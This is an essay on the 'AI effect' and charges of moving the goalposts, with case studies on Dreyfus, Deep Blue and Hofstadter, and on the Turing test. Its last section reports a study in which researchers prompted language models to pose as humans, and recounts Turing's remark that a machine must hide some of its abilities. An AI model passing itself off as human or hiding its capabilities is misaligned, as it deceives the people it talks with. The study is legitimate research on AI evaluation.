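# Moving the goalposts on AI: are skeptics and warners held to the same standard?

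## What the AI effect is, and how to test a charge of moving the goalposts

The AI effect is the tendency to stop counting a capability as intelligence once a machine has it. Chess is the usual example. For decades people treated strong play as the mark of a thinking mind, but after IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, many of them called it fast calculation. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have complained about this habit for half a century, because it seems to make it impossible for a machine to succeed. Their critics answer that each success showed how little intelligence the task had required. A similar dispute surrounds people who warn of dangers from AI. When a danger does not appear, they say that the warning worked or that the harm is still coming. Any of these replies may be correct in a given case. It is hard to tell an honest change of mind from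 an evasion without favoring the side one already agrees with.

### The first statements and their wording

Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped found computer science, described the psychology behind the AI effect in 1948. In "Intelligent Machinery", a report for the National Physical Laboratory, he wrote that whether people regard something as intelligent depends as much on their "own state of mind and training" as on the thing itself. When people can explain and predict a machine's behavior, he added, "we have little temptation to imagine intelligence". The report stayed unpublished in his lifetime, according to *The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook*.

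Turing made the remark without complaint, then described a small experiment in which a judge plays chess against a human being and a "paper machine", a person who mechanically follows written rules, and may find it hard to tell which is which. His remark does not mention anyone who changes a standard after a machine has met it. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) makes that connection by interpreting Turing as prepared for experts who would explain machine intelligence away. The paper defines the AI effect as people assuming that a task requires intelligence while machines fail at it, then reclassifying the task once a machine succeeds. It also describes the opposite error, the ELIZA effect, named after a 1960s chatbot, in which people easily imagine intelligence in a program that has little. Turing had noticed this too, writing that playing chess against a machine feels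 like pitting one's wits against "something alive".

Larry Tesler, a computer scientist who worked at Stanford's AI laboratory and later at Xerox's research center in Palo Alto, gave the complaint its best-known form. Most people quote him as saying that AI is whatever "hasn't been done yet". Douglas Hofstadter made the saying famous as Tesler's Theorem in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979). Tesler corrected the common version in the *CV* on his website, writing that he had actually said "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". He estimated that he made the remark in about 1970.

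The correction matters because the two versions describe different changes. In the misquotation, people stop calling a program "AI" once it works and treat it as ordinary software. In Tesler's own wording, they change what they count as intelligence. He explained that many people define humanity partly by its supposedly unique intelligence, and so conclude that whatever a machine or an animal can do must be something other than intelligence.

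In the 25th-anniversary edition of *Machines Who Think*, a history of AI based on interviews with its pioneers, the historian Pamela McCorduck (2004) described an "odd paradox": other fields absorb the working results of AI, and AI researchers keep only the problems that nobody has solved. Her complaint there is about what gets labeled AI. Another line of hers, which the technology blog Daring Fireball (2016) reprinted, is about intelligence itself. She wrote that each time somebody got a computer to play good checkers or solve simple problems, a "chorus of critics" replied that this was not thinking.

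Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, said in *Wired* magazine in March 2002 that once researchers work out a piece of the puzzle, people call it "just a computation". Eighteen months earlier, HPCwire (2000) had quoted Chuck Thorpe of Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute as saying, "As soon as something works, it's no longer considered artificial intelligence."

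All of these complaints come from people who worked in AI or sympathized with it. McCorduck, for example, considered what AI programs do "a form of thinking". The sayings are good evidence that AI researchers felt unfairly denied credit, but we can't use them to check whether the researchers were, because none includes a named critic, the standard that critic had set, or evidence that the critic later abandoned it.

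### Honest revisions and immunizing strategies

A critic can have good reasons for dropping a standard. People chose chess, translation and conversation as proxy tests of intelligence because a person who does them well can usually do much else. If a machine masters one of these tasks but has none of the other abilities, the task is no longer a reliable sign of intelligence. *The Manifest Destiny of Artificial Intelligence*, in American Scientist, put this view without hostility to the machines, suggesting that we marvel at how much they accomplish "without any genuine intelligence".

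*Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) presents both the accusation and the defense. The accusation is that people change the definition of intelligence after every success, apparently on purpose, to exclude the most sophisticated system. The defense is that new tests "simply reflect an increasing understanding of what intelligence is". Stated this generally, both accounts fit every case, so choosing between them requires another criterion.

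Philosophers of science have long studied the same problem, since scientists also adjust their hypotheses when results go against them. An immunizing strategy is a way of arguing that protects a claim from any possible counterevidence. Karl Popper, who held that a scientific theory must forbid something, found that people can "immunize" any theory against criticism, and he credited the word to the philosopher Hans Albert (passage reproduced in lecture slides by Ondráček, 2021). Maarten Boudry and Johan Braeckman gave a stricter definition in 2011, which Boudry repeats in *The Hypothesis That Saves the Day* (2013). They define an immunizing strategy as an argument that supporters bring in from outside a belief system and that makes the system "more or less invulnerable to rational argumentation and/or empirical evidence". When a feature of the belief system itself has this effect, they call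 it an epistemic defense mechanism.

Both kinds of protection can appear in arguments about AI. A critic who had never mentioned method before and answers a success with "but it used brute force" adds a protection from outside the belief. A critic who defines intelligence as whatever machines cannot do has built the protection into the belief, because that definition rules out machine intelligence without any experiment.

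Boudry took his examples from parapsychology and astrology. Some parapsychologists have explained failed experiments by a negative psychic force that skeptical observers give off. An astrologer whose forecast from a birth date fails may say that the moment of conception counted instead. Boudry faults the way people use such excuses more than the logic behind them. The astrologer brings up conception only after a forecast fails, which Boudry calls an asymmetry, and the same excuse would fit any failure.

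Some ways of rescuing a claim from a failed prediction are legitimate, however. Imre Lakatos, a Hungarian-born philosopher of science, started from the observation that nobody tests a hypothesis in isolation. A prediction follows from a bundle of assumptions, and when it fails, logic does not determine which assumption to drop. In the case of AI, the bundle might include the claims that no machine is intelligent and that only an intelligent being could play chess at master level. If a machine plays at that level, the two claims cannot both be true. The critic can drop either one, so giving up the claim about chess breaks no rule of logic.

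Lakatos therefore judged a revision by what it produces. It is progressive if it yields new predictions, and degenerating if it only absorbs failures. Nineteenth-century astronomers found that Uranus strayed from the path Newton's theory predicted. They kept the theory, supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus, and calculated where that planet had to be. Johann Galle pointed his telescope there and found Neptune. Urbain Le Verrier, one of the two men who made that calculation, later proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan, to explain an anomaly in Mercury's orbit. Nobody saw it or could explain why it should be invisible, and astronomers soon dropped the idea. Le Verrier was wrong about Vulcan, but he had not evaded anything, because his colleagues could look for the planet and fail to find it.

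In *Summits and Goalposts*, a university teacher who writes on Substack as gus1365199 applies Lakatos's distinction to AI. The essay argues that some abandoned criteria were false summits, which look like the top until someone stands on them. Its example comes from a seminar on friendship with chatbots. A student who had friends known only through text noticed an unspoken assumption that they would meet if one of them traveled near the other. The comparison with a chatbot, which cannot meet anyone, made this assumption visible. The essay then applies Lakatos's test for scientists to critics, whose revisions are legitimate if they put forward a positive account, with new instruments and new predictions, rather than only adding denials to protect a conclusion they had already reached.

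The friendship example also shows how hard the judgment can be, because a criterion that comes to light only after a machine has met all the others looks much like one invented for the occasion. One check is to apply the criterion to cases that don't involve machines. Anyone who says that friendship requires the possibility of meeting must also say that two pen pals who could never travel are not friends, even if that seems wrong. Boudry reports a second difficulty, raised by the philosopher Adolf Grünbaum. A revision may have no known testable consequences when someone first proposes it but acquire them later as methods improve, so calling it degenerating is a judgment on its record so far.

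### Warners, and two kinds of skeptic

People who publicly predict serious harm from AI, or warners for short, can protect a claim in much the same way. They may have to explain a quiet outcome, a period after a warning in which the feared harm does not occur or occurs on a much smaller scale. The aftermath of OpenAI's 2019 warning about its text generator GPT-2 is a much-discussed case. A warner may offer a prevention explanation, which is the claim that precautions prompted by the warning caused the quiet outcome, or may say that the harm is still to come. Either explanation can be true. Engineers can prevent a bridge from collapsing under traffic, for example, by closing it in time. But both explanations can also work like the excuses that Boudry collected, such as a believer's assurance that a ritual has succeeded but its effects are not visible yet. A prevention explanation becomes more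 credible, as the Neptune hypothesis did, by predicting something further, for instance that the harm did appear in places where nobody took the precautions.

The word "skeptic" also has two meanings here. A capability skeptic doubts that AI systems have, or will soon have, general or human-like intelligence. The computer scientist Yann LeCun is a capability skeptic. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites his statement that current systems are not even as smart as a household cat, and contrasts it with the view of Geoffrey Hinton, another prominent researcher, that large language models (programs trained on huge amounts of text to produce text) are intelligent and understand what they read. A risk skeptic doubts that AI poses the large dangers that warners describe, whatever they think of its capabilities.

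A person can hold one of these doubts without the other. Someone may believe that language models understand nothing and fear them for that reason, since a system without understanding could fail unpredictably in a hospital or a weapon. McCorduck held nearly the opposite views. She believed that machines think and found the dangerous scenarios "entirely plausible", but still thought the chance was worth taking. A machine's success on a hard test therefore bears directly on what capability skeptics claim and only indirectly on what risk skeptics claim. If the feared harm does not occur, that supports the risk skeptics but is very little evidence about whether the machine is intelligent.

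### Four questions for every case

The AI effect is a tendency that experimenters can look for in a population. Moving the goalposts is an act by a particular person, who replaces a stated criterion after events have met it to avoid giving up the original claim. A stated criterion is a test or outcome that a named person said in advance would settle the question or bear on it. Four questions are enough to examine a charge of moving the goalposts, and they apply to skeptics and warners alike.

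1. What did a named person say in advance?
2. Did events meet that criterion?
3. What did the same person say afterwards?
4. Did the new criterion bring an independent reason and a new prediction that could fail?

Whether someone has moved the goalposts often depends on the exact words of their earlier statement. A critic who says that a machine that cannot play chess is not intelligent has made chess a necessary condition, and has said nothing about machines that can play. Only a critic who said that playing chess well would be sufficient for intelligence, or at least strong evidence of it, needs to concede anything when a machine wins. Warnings can also be conditional. "If companies release this system without safeguards, fraud will rise sharply within a year" can be tested only if companies release the system without safeguards. A warner who says only that something "could" happen has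 given no probability, so the warning is nearly impossible to refute, and the warner can claim little credit if the harm occurs.

People can often honestly disagree about whether a result met a criterion, because tests have terms, such as how long the test lasts, who the opponent is and what help is allowed. A critic who argues that a result did not satisfy the original terms may be arguing badly, but is still defending the original criterion rather than replacing it. A critic who says nothing afterward, or who concedes, has not revised the criterion either. Someone has moved the goalposts only if the record shows that the same person later set a new standard.

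The last question separates the two sorts of revision. An independent reason is one that the person would have had to accept even without the embarrassing result. A new prediction names a result that would make the person concede. The "brute force" reply shows why the reason has to be a strong one. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* points out that evolution, too, arrived at the human brain by something like brute force, so a critic who disqualifies a machine on this ground needs to explain why the same objection doesn't apply to people.

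### Why a charge against "the skeptics" usually fails

Most accusations don't name anyone who moved the goalposts. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, an essay by Deni Ellis Béchard, argues that each time AI passes the bar for human skills, "we raise it". Semafor's *AI keeps pushing intelligence boundaries* (2025) repeated the argument, saying that the goalposts for what "we" call intelligence keep shifting. Béchard may well be right that public expectations have risen, but a charge of bad faith requires one person who set the old criterion and then the new one. If one philosopher said in 1970 that chess would prove intelligence, and another said in 2000 that only open conversation would, they simply disagreed, and neither moved the goalposts.

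*Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) collects differing definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a disputed term for AI with the breadth of human cognitive ability. In 1997, the physicist Mark Gubrud defined it as systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed and can do essentially any industrial or military job that would otherwise need a human mind. OpenAI defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Another definition in the collection requires consciousness, and another requires a body. A machine could meet OpenAI's definition but fail the one that requires consciousness, and someone who heard these two definitions from different people, one after the other, would get the impression that the goalposts had moved.

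Critics as a group can also seem to move the goalposts when no individual critic has changed their criterion. Imagine ten critics, each with a fixed test, ranging from playing checkers to doing original science. Machines pass the three easiest tests, and those three critics concede and stop writing about the subject. The remaining seven mention only the harder tests, so anyone who reads "the critics" every few years will see the bar go up. The same selection applies to warners. Those who admit that their prediction failed drop out of the debate, and the warnings still in circulation are the ones that have not yet come due.

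The crowd problem is not an excuse in every case, however. A person who publicly cites somebody else's criterion as decisive is answerable for it from then on. Organizations can also state criteria, and the same collection describes one that had two. Besides its economic definition of AGI, OpenAI had reportedly signed an agreement with Microsoft under which it would have achieved AGI only when it developed systems that could generate at least $100 billion in profits. This was not moving the goalposts, because no system had met the first standard when OpenAI accepted the second.

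### The price of a revision

Dropping a test has a cost that people seldom notice, and a short piece of probability theory makes it visible. Write H for a hypothesis and E for a possible result. P(H) is the probability that someone gives the hypothesis now, and P(H|E) is the probability that the same person would give it after learning that E had happened. Then

P(H) = P(H|E) P(E) + P(H|not E) P(not E).

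A person's present belief is the average of the beliefs they would hold after each possible result, weighted by how likely each result is. If one of two results, E or not-E, would raise the belief, the other must lower it. If E would leave the belief unchanged, not-E must too, since an average of two values cannot equal one of them and differ from the other.

A capability skeptic might think that a system has a 0.2 probability of being intelligent, and that an intelligent system would pass a certain test with probability 0.9 and an unintelligent one with probability 0.1. The overall chance of a pass is then 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26. A pass should raise the skeptic's probability that the system is intelligent to 0.18 / 0.26, or about 0.69, and a failure should lower it to 0.02 / 0.74, or about 0.03.

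Now the system passes, and the skeptic says that unintelligent systems would also pass such a test with probability 0.9. A pass then leaves the probability at 0.2, as the skeptic wanted, but so does a failure. On this revised estimate, any earlier failures the skeptic cited were not evidence against the system either.

The same calculation applies to a warner. Suppose the warner gives a probability of 0.5 to a danger being real, and a quiet year has probability 0.6 if the danger is real and 0.95 if it is not. A quiet year then has an overall probability of 0.775 and lowers the warner's belief to 0.3 / 0.775, or about 0.39. Harm would raise it to 0.2 / 0.225, or about 0.89. The rise is larger than the fall because harm is less likely, and the two changes cancel out when weighted by their probabilities, as the rule requires. If the warner responds to a quiet year by saying that it was 0.95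 likely either way, the belief stays at 0.5. It would also have stayed at 0.5 after a disaster, so this warner can no longer cite any later harm of that kind as vindication.

Few people revise so completely. The table adds an intermediate step for each side, in which the person weakens the test without abolishing it.

| Assumption about the test or outcome | Belief before | After a pass, or after quiet | After a failure, or after harm |
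|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptic: unintelligent systems pass 0.1 of the time | 0.20 | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| Skeptic: they pass 0.5 of the time | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| Skeptic: they pass 0.9 of the time | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Warner: quiet is 0.6 likely if the danger is real | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.89 |
| Warner: quiet is 0.8 likely if the danger is real | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.80 |
| Warner: quiet is 0.95 likely if the danger is real | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

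Anyone who rejects a test must discard its past results along with the latest one, which matters when the starting belief already reflects those results. Suppose that the skeptic arrived at 0.2 by counting one earlier failure of the same system at the same kind of test. By the original figures, the skeptic must have been at 0.69 before that failure. If the skeptic now rejects the test, the failure no longer counts and the belief returns to 0.69, exactly where accepting the pass would have put it. Similarly, if an earlier incident had helped to raise the warner's belief to 0.5, the belief was at about 0.11 before the incident. A warner who declares such outcomes uninformative has to return to 0.11, well below the 0.39 that would have followed from counting the quiet year as evidence. The numbers are only illustrations, but the same reasoning applies to any others.

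### When new knowledge justifies the change

A skeptic may still change the figure for unintelligent systems after learning something about how the machine passed. The standard example is Clever Hans, a horse that appeared to solve arithmetic problems in the early 1900s, until it emerged that his owner was unconsciously giving him subtle cues to the right answer. *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (2025) compares Hans to programs that recognize objects in photographs. These programs were sometimes more accurate than people on ordinary images, but their accuracy collapsed when researchers altered the images in ways that no human observer could see. The programs turned out to rely mostly on superficial features such as texture.

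Both discoveries satisfy the last of the four questions. If the owner's cues explained the answers, Hans should fail whenever the owner did not know the answer or stood out of sight, and that prediction could have been wrong. Both discoveries also change how earlier results should be read. Once people knew about the cues, they had to discount all of the horse's earlier successes, including any that suited a favorite theory. A machine may likewise pass a test by a general method or by one that works only on that test, and success alone does not show which it used.

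"We now know how it works" is a much weaker reason, though it can sound like the same one. Engineers can describe any computer program, at some level, as a series of computations. If that were enough to disqualify a machine, only machines that nobody understood could count as intelligent, which is the reaction that Turing described and Brooks complained of. The cues given to Hans, by contrast, explained both why he could do sums in front of his owner and why he could not do them elsewhere. An explanation of this kind identifies a shortcut and shows where performance will fail. Calling a program "just a computation" does neither, because the description applies to every program, whether or not it fails.

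A skeptic can honestly discount a recent pass and still count the earlier failures only if an unintelligent system became more likely to pass in between. That chance may have been 0.1 for years and then jumped to 0.9, for example because someone published the test questions and later systems learned from text that included them. Warners can likewise argue that harm became unlikely only after companies adopted a particular precaution. Both have to say what changed and when, which lets other people check the claim. If the skeptic is right, the system should do badly on fresh questions, and if the warner is right, the harm should have been more common before the precaution than after.

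## Chess and Deep Blue

Computer chess is the oldest dispute about machine intelligence in which named people recorded predictions that were later tested. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that a digital computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took forty years, and by then both believers and doubters had published their predictions.

### Dreyfus against Mac Hack

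Two years before Simon's deadline, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the forecast in a paper for the RAND Corporation, a California research institute. Dreyfus (1965) reported in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* that a program by Simon and two colleagues had lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old novice in October 1960. He concluded that "no chess program can play even amateur chess".

Dreyfus also had a theory of why the programs were weak. He argued that a human player first "zeroes in" on a part of the board that looks promising or dangerous, guided by a vague awareness of the whole position. Only then does the player "count out" particular moves and replies. In his view, a digital computer can only count out, which is enough for checkers, where few moves are possible at each turn, but not for chess, where the possibilities multiply too quickly. Dreyfus therefore classed chess among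 the activities open to programming "to only a small extent". He wrote that significant progress on them would have to wait for an entirely different sort of computer, and that existing computers were near their limit.

In 1967 Dreyfus lost a chess game to Mac Hack, a program written by Richard Greenblatt at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Seymour Papert, an AI researcher there, had arranged the game. SIGART, a newsletter for AI researchers, printed the moves, and its only comment was Dreyfus's own phrase about amateur chess. *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (Papert, 1968) recounts that Dreyfus indignantly accused the newsletter of misquoting him, saying that he had stated a fact, not made a prediction. *The chess game “Hubert Dreyfus vs. Mac Hack Ⅵ” (1967) annotated* (2017) notes that Dreyfus called himself a "rank amateur" in his later book, *What Computers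 Can't Do*. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books thought that the book admitted the defeat "a trifle gracelessly".

Dreyfus was right about the sentence, which is in the present tense and comes at the end of a survey of existing programs. But the rest of the paper did look ahead, because it used the weakness of those programs as evidence of a lasting limit on digital computers. Papert pressed him by asking whether Mac Hack counted as a significant development. If it did not, the supposed limit allowed machines to play respectable tournament chess, and the optimists whom Dreyfus had accused of something close to self-delusion were not deluded. If it did, his method of finding the limit was unreliable.

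The dilemma is fair, but Dreyfus could escape a clear verdict in 1967 because he had never said how well a program would have to play to refute him, so nobody can show that he changed his standard. Deep Blue's victory thirty years later is harder to reconcile with his paper, since Deep Blue was a digital computer and "only a small extent" can hardly describe beating the world champion. In 2005 Dennett and Dreyfus debated a much larger question than whether such a machine can play chess, in *Did Deep Blue's Win over Kasparov Prove That Artificial Intelligence Has Succeeded?*

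### Papert's objection about the idealized human

Papert also accused Dreyfus of comparing machines with a human being who does not exist, which he called the "superhuman human fallacy". His main example was a passage about betting on horses. Dreyfus had pointed out that any number of facts might decide a race, such as a horse's allergy to goldenrod or a quarrel between the jockey and the owner, and that a machine that left out some of these facts to finish its calculation would sometimes do worse than an intelligent person. Papert replied that any person who is not "superhumanly quick-witted, well-informed and objective" will also sometimes do worse than somebody else.

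Papert thought Dreyfus's argument depended on two meanings of "intelligence". In his view, Dreyfus proved that machines could not have an unlimited, infallible kind, then criticized AI researchers as though he had proved that machines could not have the ordinary kind. Papert wanted critics to ask how well a machine plays instead of whether it can play, and to take account of its size. He objected that Dreyfus had drawn conclusions about all digital computers from the "puny machines" of the first decade, without considering what machines with a thousand or a million times the capacity might do.

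Papert's objection does not rule out every comparison between machines and people. Dreyfus was using a very modest human standard when he mentioned the ten-year-old, and Papert could answer only that the program had not been fully debugged. But the horse-racing argument fails for the reason Papert gave. Someone who wants to know whether a machine falls short of human intelligence has to compare it with an actual human being and keep to that person when the machine improves.

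### Hofstadter's speculation and the machine that refuted it

Douglas Hofstadter made a clearer prediction than Dreyfus. Near the end of *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, he listed ten questions about AI with his own speculations, warning that his opinions might change. Asked whether there would be chess programs that could beat anyone, he answered no. He thought some programs might be able to beat anyone, but they would be "programs of general intelligence", as temperamental as people, and might refuse a game because they would rather talk about poetry.

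IBM's Deep Blue first played a match against Garry Kasparov, the world champion, in February 1996. It won the opening game, but Kasparov won the match 4–2 (Horgan, *The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move*). For the rematch in May 1997, the IBM team built hardware that could analyze 200 million positions a second and improved how the program judged positions, according to Lake (1997). Deep Blue won 3½–2½. *Kasparov on machine intelligence* (Friedel, 2026) describes this as the first match a machine won against a world champion in standard tournament play.

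Deep Blue chose its moves by search and evaluation. According to The Dish's *An Architect of A.I* (2013), the program considered each legal move, the opponent's replies, its own replies to those, and so on for six or more steps. It then scored each resulting position with an evaluation function, which added up features that chess players care about, using weights that the engineers had adjusted by hand.

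To see how the scores determine a move, suppose the program can play A or B. After A, the opponent has two replies, which lead to positions worth +3 and −5 to the program. After B, the replies lead to +1 and 0. The program assumes the opponent will choose the reply with the lower score, so A is worth −5 and B is worth 0, and the program plays B. Deep Blue applied the same rule at every level of an enormous tree of moves.

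Speed mattered because the number of possible move sequences multiplies with each step ahead. Papert put the average number of legal moves at about 30 in chess and 7 in checkers. Looking six steps ahead therefore produces 7⁶, or about 118,000, sequences in checkers, but 30⁶, or 729 million, in chess. A machine that examines 200 million positions a second can examine 729 million in less than four seconds. *A Gamut of Games* (Schaeffer, 2001) puts Kasparov's speed at two positions a second, at which rate he would need more than eleven years. Looking two steps further would take even the machine almost an hour, so chess programs also stop examining a move once they find a reply that makes it worse than another move.

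Dreyfus thought this multiplication would make counting out fail. He was right that people do not play chess by counting out, but wrong to infer that a digital computer could not win that way.

Nothing in the procedure applies outside chess. A score for the safety of a king is useless for translating a sentence or planning a journey. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, made the point in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* by observing that Deep Blue could not answer whether a bishop on a black square would ever reach a white one, or even what checkmate is. His complaint avoids Papert's fallacy because ordinary people, even beginners at chess, can easily answer such questions.

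After the 1996 match, Davis wrote that events had disproved Hofstadter's speculation, but that in a deeper sense the match proved Hofstadter "profoundly right", since Kasparov had won by stepping back from the game and working out where the machine was weak. Davis added that the essential point about abstraction would remain even if a later program overcame this ability. But if a defeat for Kasparov would not have counted against the point, his victory was not evidence for it.

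### What people said about the matches

Hofstadter had lowered his opinion of chess before Kasparov lost his match to Deep Blue. In a New York Times report from February 1996, archived by The Spokesman-Review as *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*, he said, "My God, I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't." He explained that Kasparov might still be a deep thinker, but that a chess player can bypass deep thinking, just as an aircraft can fly without flapping its wings. According to the report, he had once ranked chess with music and literature as a creative activity, but a decade of progress by computers had persuaded him to rank it lower.

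Simon, in the same report, admitted that his ten-year forecast had been wrong. He had expected programs to succeed by selecting promising moves, as people do, and had not understood how far brute force would take them. But he still called what Deep Blue did "thinking", because it combined brute force with some ability to discard useless moves. Drew McDermott, another AI researcher, had told his students after the first match that computers would need many more years to challenge the best players. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, McDermott (1997) admitted that he too had been wrong, and noted that many people were rushing to deny that the machine was intelligent.

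The philosopher John Searle was one of those who denied it, and had done so before the second match. He called chess mathematically trivial, because every position has a best move, and compared Deep Blue to a pocket calculator. He said human intelligence requires consciousness. Searle did not adopt this standard in response to a machine's win at chess, though one may object that it is hard to test. His standard was the same in 2011, when IBM's Watson won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and *Communications of the ACM* quoted him making a similar objection, that the program did not know it had won.

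IBM wrote in its FAQ that the short answer to whether Deep Blue used artificial intelligence was "no". *Deep Blue, human intelligence and AI* (Taylor and Bringsjord, 1997) records a reply by Larry Taylor, an AI researcher, who called this ridiculous. Few problems had been more closely identified with AI since the 1950s, he wrote, and now that the researchers had won, "don't take it away from us!"

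### McCarthy's racing fruit flies

John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name, apparently disagreed with Taylor. In *John McCarthy*, the computer scientist Bertrand Meyer recalls hearing him complain, "As soon as it works, no one calls it AI any more." The evidence for the quote is secondhand, since Garson's *Quote*, a history of such sayings with dates, traces the attribution to Meyer's account of October 2011.

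McCarthy's opinion of Deep Blue is better documented, because he published it a month after the match. In *AI as Sport*, McCarthy (1997) borrowed a comparison between chess and *Drosophila*, the fruit fly that geneticists study because it is convenient for experiments. He wrote that chess could have served AI in the same way, but programmers had behaved like geneticists who spent their careers breeding fruit flies for racing. He thought this would have produced "some science" but mainly very fast flies.

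He named abilities that programs had lost or never acquired. Early programs discarded unpromising moves without examining them, as people do. Programmers largely abandoned this in about 1969, because the programs sometimes discarded good moves and faster computers could examine every move. An early Soviet program could also reject a move because a similar one had failed in a parallel position, while the programs of 1997 rejected the same moves millions of times. People also divide a board into regions, study each one and then consider how they interact, which the programs could not do.

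McCarthy turned the last point into a test, so his objection was much more than "just a computation". He predicted that on a board 8 squares by 32, people would play almost as well as on an ordinary one, while programs of the existing kind could no longer search deeply. He also expected these programs to remain weak at Go, where a player can have up to 361 possible moves. Programs of that kind never mastered Go, although AlphaGo later won by another method.

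His testimony carries extra weight because he was not a skeptic about machine intelligence. He wanted AI to succeed and resented the habit of denying it credit, yet he thought that this program had substituted "computer power for thought". He still saw chess as a useful test, and proposed tournaments with severe limits on computation so that programs would have to win by better methods.

### Did Hofstadter move the goalposts?

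The four questions are easy to answer in Hofstadter's case. He stated his expectation in 1979, and by May 1997 Deep Blue had beaten the best human player. He had already said publicly that he had been wrong about chess. His reason also didn't depend on his own opinions, since anyone could learn how Deep Blue worked and confirm that it did nothing else.

Hofstadter also had good reason to change his view of chess. He had predicted that a program able to beat anyone at chess would also be generally intelligent. Deep Blue could play that well without being generally intelligent, so it refuted his prediction instead of passing a test for intelligence. He could have kept his old view only by claiming that Deep Blue was generally intelligent, which Davis's questions about bishops and checkmate make absurd.

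Later chess programs support this part of the revision. They became stronger than any human player without becoming able to discuss poetry, an ability Hofstadter had expected to accompany such skill at chess. Computers that could discuss poetry eventually came from work on language.

But this history supports a weaker claim than the one he made in 1996. It shows that excellent chess does not require general intelligence. Whether it requires "thought" depends on what the word means, and Simon, who knew the same facts about the program, applied the word more broadly. Anyone who accepts the revision must also discount Dreyfus's favorite anecdote, a chess program's defeat by a ten-year-old in 1960.

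Hofstadter's new standard was less satisfactory than his reason for dropping the old one. He now placed music and writing above chess because, in the reporter's paraphrase, "they require a soul", which nobody can test a program for. He did say that he would find it "a terrible thing" if a computer created music or literature at an artistic level, but he set no threshold for that level. In a 2013 profile, which Longreads excerpted as *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think*, he still dismissed Deep Blue with "so what?", because its play explained nothing about how Kasparov understands a chessboard.

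In a 2023 interview quoted in *Douglas Hoftstadter concerned about AI xrisk*, Hofstadter said that the accelerating progress in AI was so unexpected that it had "caught me off guard". He described a terror like that of an oncoming tsunami and thought it conceivable that AI systems would destroy humanity or make it insignificant. He could instead have said that language models bypass thinking when they write, as he had said Deep Blue did at chess, and he could have given that reply to almost any success.

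This is good evidence that his doubts about machines were always open to revision. It does not show that his new opinion is correct, and that opinion is harder to check than the old one. IBM built the kind of program that he thought in 1979 nobody would build, but in 2023 he spoke of what was "conceivable", without giving a date or a probability.

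## The Turing test and the dispute over whether AGI has arrived

Deep Blue could only play chess. Nearly half a century before it won, Turing had proposed a test that no such single-purpose program could pass, because the questions can be about anything. His 1950 paper "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" called it the imitation game, though it is now better known as the Turing test. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden witnesses, one human and one machine, and then decides which is the human. Each witness tries to convince the interrogator that it is the human.

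Turing thought the question of whether machines can think was too vague to discuss, so he proposed the imitation game instead. He predicted that in about fifty years computers would play it so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of telling the computer from the human after five minutes of questioning. He also thought that by the end of the century educated people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. Neither prediction had come true by 2000, and people still disagreed in 2026 about whether machines can think.

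In one of Turing's imagined exchanges, the interrogator asks for the sum of two five-digit numbers. The witness waits half a minute and gets it wrong. A machine that answered correctly and at once would give itself away, so it has to hide some abilities to play the game well. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran, commenting on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, points out that the word "intelligence" occurs only once in Turing's paper after the title. Turing proposed a test for thinking, and others were mostly responsible for making it a test for general intelligence.

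### A chatbot that beat the humans

Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, reported the first good evidence of a machine passing the three-party game. They recruited 126 psychology students at the University of California San Diego and then, to test whether the result held, 158 participants from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant played eight rounds, some as interrogator and some as human witness. The interrogator chatted with a human and a machine at once on a split screen for up to five minutes, then said which was human and why. The analysis covered 1,023 games, with a median length of eight messages.

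The machine witnesses were two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4.5, two of Meta's Llama 3.1, one of OpenAI's older GPT-4o, and the 1960s program ELIZA. Jones and Bergen instructed all the language models to convince the interrogator that they were human. They also gave one version each of GPT-4.5 and Llama the persona of a nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who likes video games, uses some slang, mostly answers in fewer than five words and doesn't pretend to know much. They had chosen this persona after trying five prompts on seven models.

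The table gives each system's win rate, the share of games in which the interrogator picked the machine over the real person.

| Machine witness | Students | Prolific | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
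| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

A machine can pass the Turing test simply because interrogators aren't paying attention. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA to rule this out. Interrogators identified ELIZA as the machine significantly more often than chance, so they were paying enough attention to recognize a weak chatbot.

GPT-4.5 won 73 percent of its games, but a perfect imitation of a human would win only half. Interrogators would have been right 73 percent of the time if they had reversed every verdict, so they did notice a difference between the witnesses but drew the wrong conclusion from it. Llama's 56 percent is closer to what Turing meant by failing to tell them apart. Turing's own forecast was much less demanding, requiring a machine to win only 30 percent of its games. GPT-4.5 and Llama did that even without the persona, and ELIZA came within three points of it on Prolific.

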